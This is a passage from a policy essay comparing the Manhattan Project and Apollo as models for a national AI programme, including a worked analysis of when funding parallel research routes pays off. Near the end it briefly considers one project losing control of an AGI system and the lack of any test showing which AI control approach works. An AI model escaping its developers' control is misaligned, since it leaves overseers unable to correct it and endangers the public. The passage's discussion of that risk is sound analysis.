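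Some differences disappear with time. Martin and Halina also wrote that AI had nothing like the Manhattan Project's money or urgency, which was fair in 2019. The largest technology companies now spend far more, and governments and companies talk about a race.

### Apollo as a better model

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept the case for a very large American programme but want it to resemble Apollo. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at one use, while Apollo was public and civilian, and its technology had many uses. They argue that a country gains more from applying AI widely than from inventing it first, and that people adopt only technology they trust. They cite nuclear power as a warning, because its association with weapons and public fear of radiation slowed its growth even though, by their count, it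 has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They also think a secret programme could provoke China into a militarised race, which China might win because it builds power stations and other infrastructure quickly.

Their programme would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural advisers once helped farmers. It would also pay for energy, data, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. Many of these are good ideas, particularly the last two, but the programme would be quite unlike Apollo. The Moon landing was a single mission with one customer, and Kantor and Whalley found that it did little for the wider economy. The programme is closer to the decentralised support for farming and computing that Mowery and colleagues recommend.

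Apollo was also part of a race with a rival superpower, and Wellerstein notes that many Americans at the time saw it as extravagant propaganda. He still considers it a more realistic model than the Manhattan Project for a programme that has to work with democratic institutions. That seems right for openness and public accountability. Apollo doesn't help with deciding what to keep secret, because it never produced anything a thief could use to cause mass harm.

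### Another traveller's journey

Ord thinks the development of the atomic bomb is worth studying, but he does not claim that AI will follow the same course. In 2022 he pointed out that the world was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies were not themselves weapons, and that companies and open academic research might do much of the work. He asks readers to treat the history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. They can learn from it about dangers and strategies they might otherwise miss.

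This is the best defence of the comparison, partly because it is so modest. After finding a strategy in the history, someone still has to check whether the reasons it worked are present in the new case. A popular example of such a strategy is to try every technical route at once, as the Americans did when separating uranium.

Ord's diagram of what the bomb required shows where this advice applies. Several parts were essential, including a source of uranium, a way to enrich it and a design for the weapon. For some parts, such as enrichment, any one of several methods would do. Trying several routes helps only where there are alternatives. Suppose a goal needs three parts, with independent chances of success of 90%, 40% and 50%. The chance of getting all three is 18%. Funding five independent routes to the 40% part, each with the same chance of success, raises the chance of getting that part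 to 92% and the overall chance to 41%. If the 40% part has no alternative, funding five routes to the 90% part raises the overall chance only to 20%.

It is also uncertain how much the parallel routes contributed to the bomb's success. The Americans finished the plutonium and uranium bombs within days of each other, so either programme might have met the deadline alone. Funding both was a sensible precaution, but it may not be why the Americans succeeded.

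The table lists the conditions that made parallel routes worthwhile in 1942 and looks for them in AI. The entries are the author's judgements.

| Condition | Enriching uranium | Building AGI | Protecting models from theft | Controlling AI more capable than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers can specify several routes | Yes | One main route, others speculative | Yes | Not yet |
| The routes fail for different reasons | Mostly | Probably not | Mostly | Unclear |
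| Tests show which route works | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Delay is very costly | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| A failed route mainly wastes money | Yes | No | Yes, if tested before use | Only until someone relies on it |

For building AGI, the last condition reverses the lesson. The Americans needed only one enrichment method to succeed, and the failure of another would have cost them money. With AGI, one project that loses control of its system could be enough for a disaster. If five projects each independently had a 5% chance of this, the chance that at least one would do so is:

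1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

A government could still fund several approaches in early research, when the systems are too weak to do much damage. It should be far more reluctant to run them all at full scale.

Protection against theft meets nearly all the conditions. A government could pay several teams to secure a data centre in different ways, have skilled attackers test each one, and adopt the best. For controlling AI more capable than people, it still makes sense to fund several approaches because nobody knows which is right. But the Manhattan Project could measure how much uranium each plant had enriched, whereas no comparable test yet exists to show which approach to control has worked.
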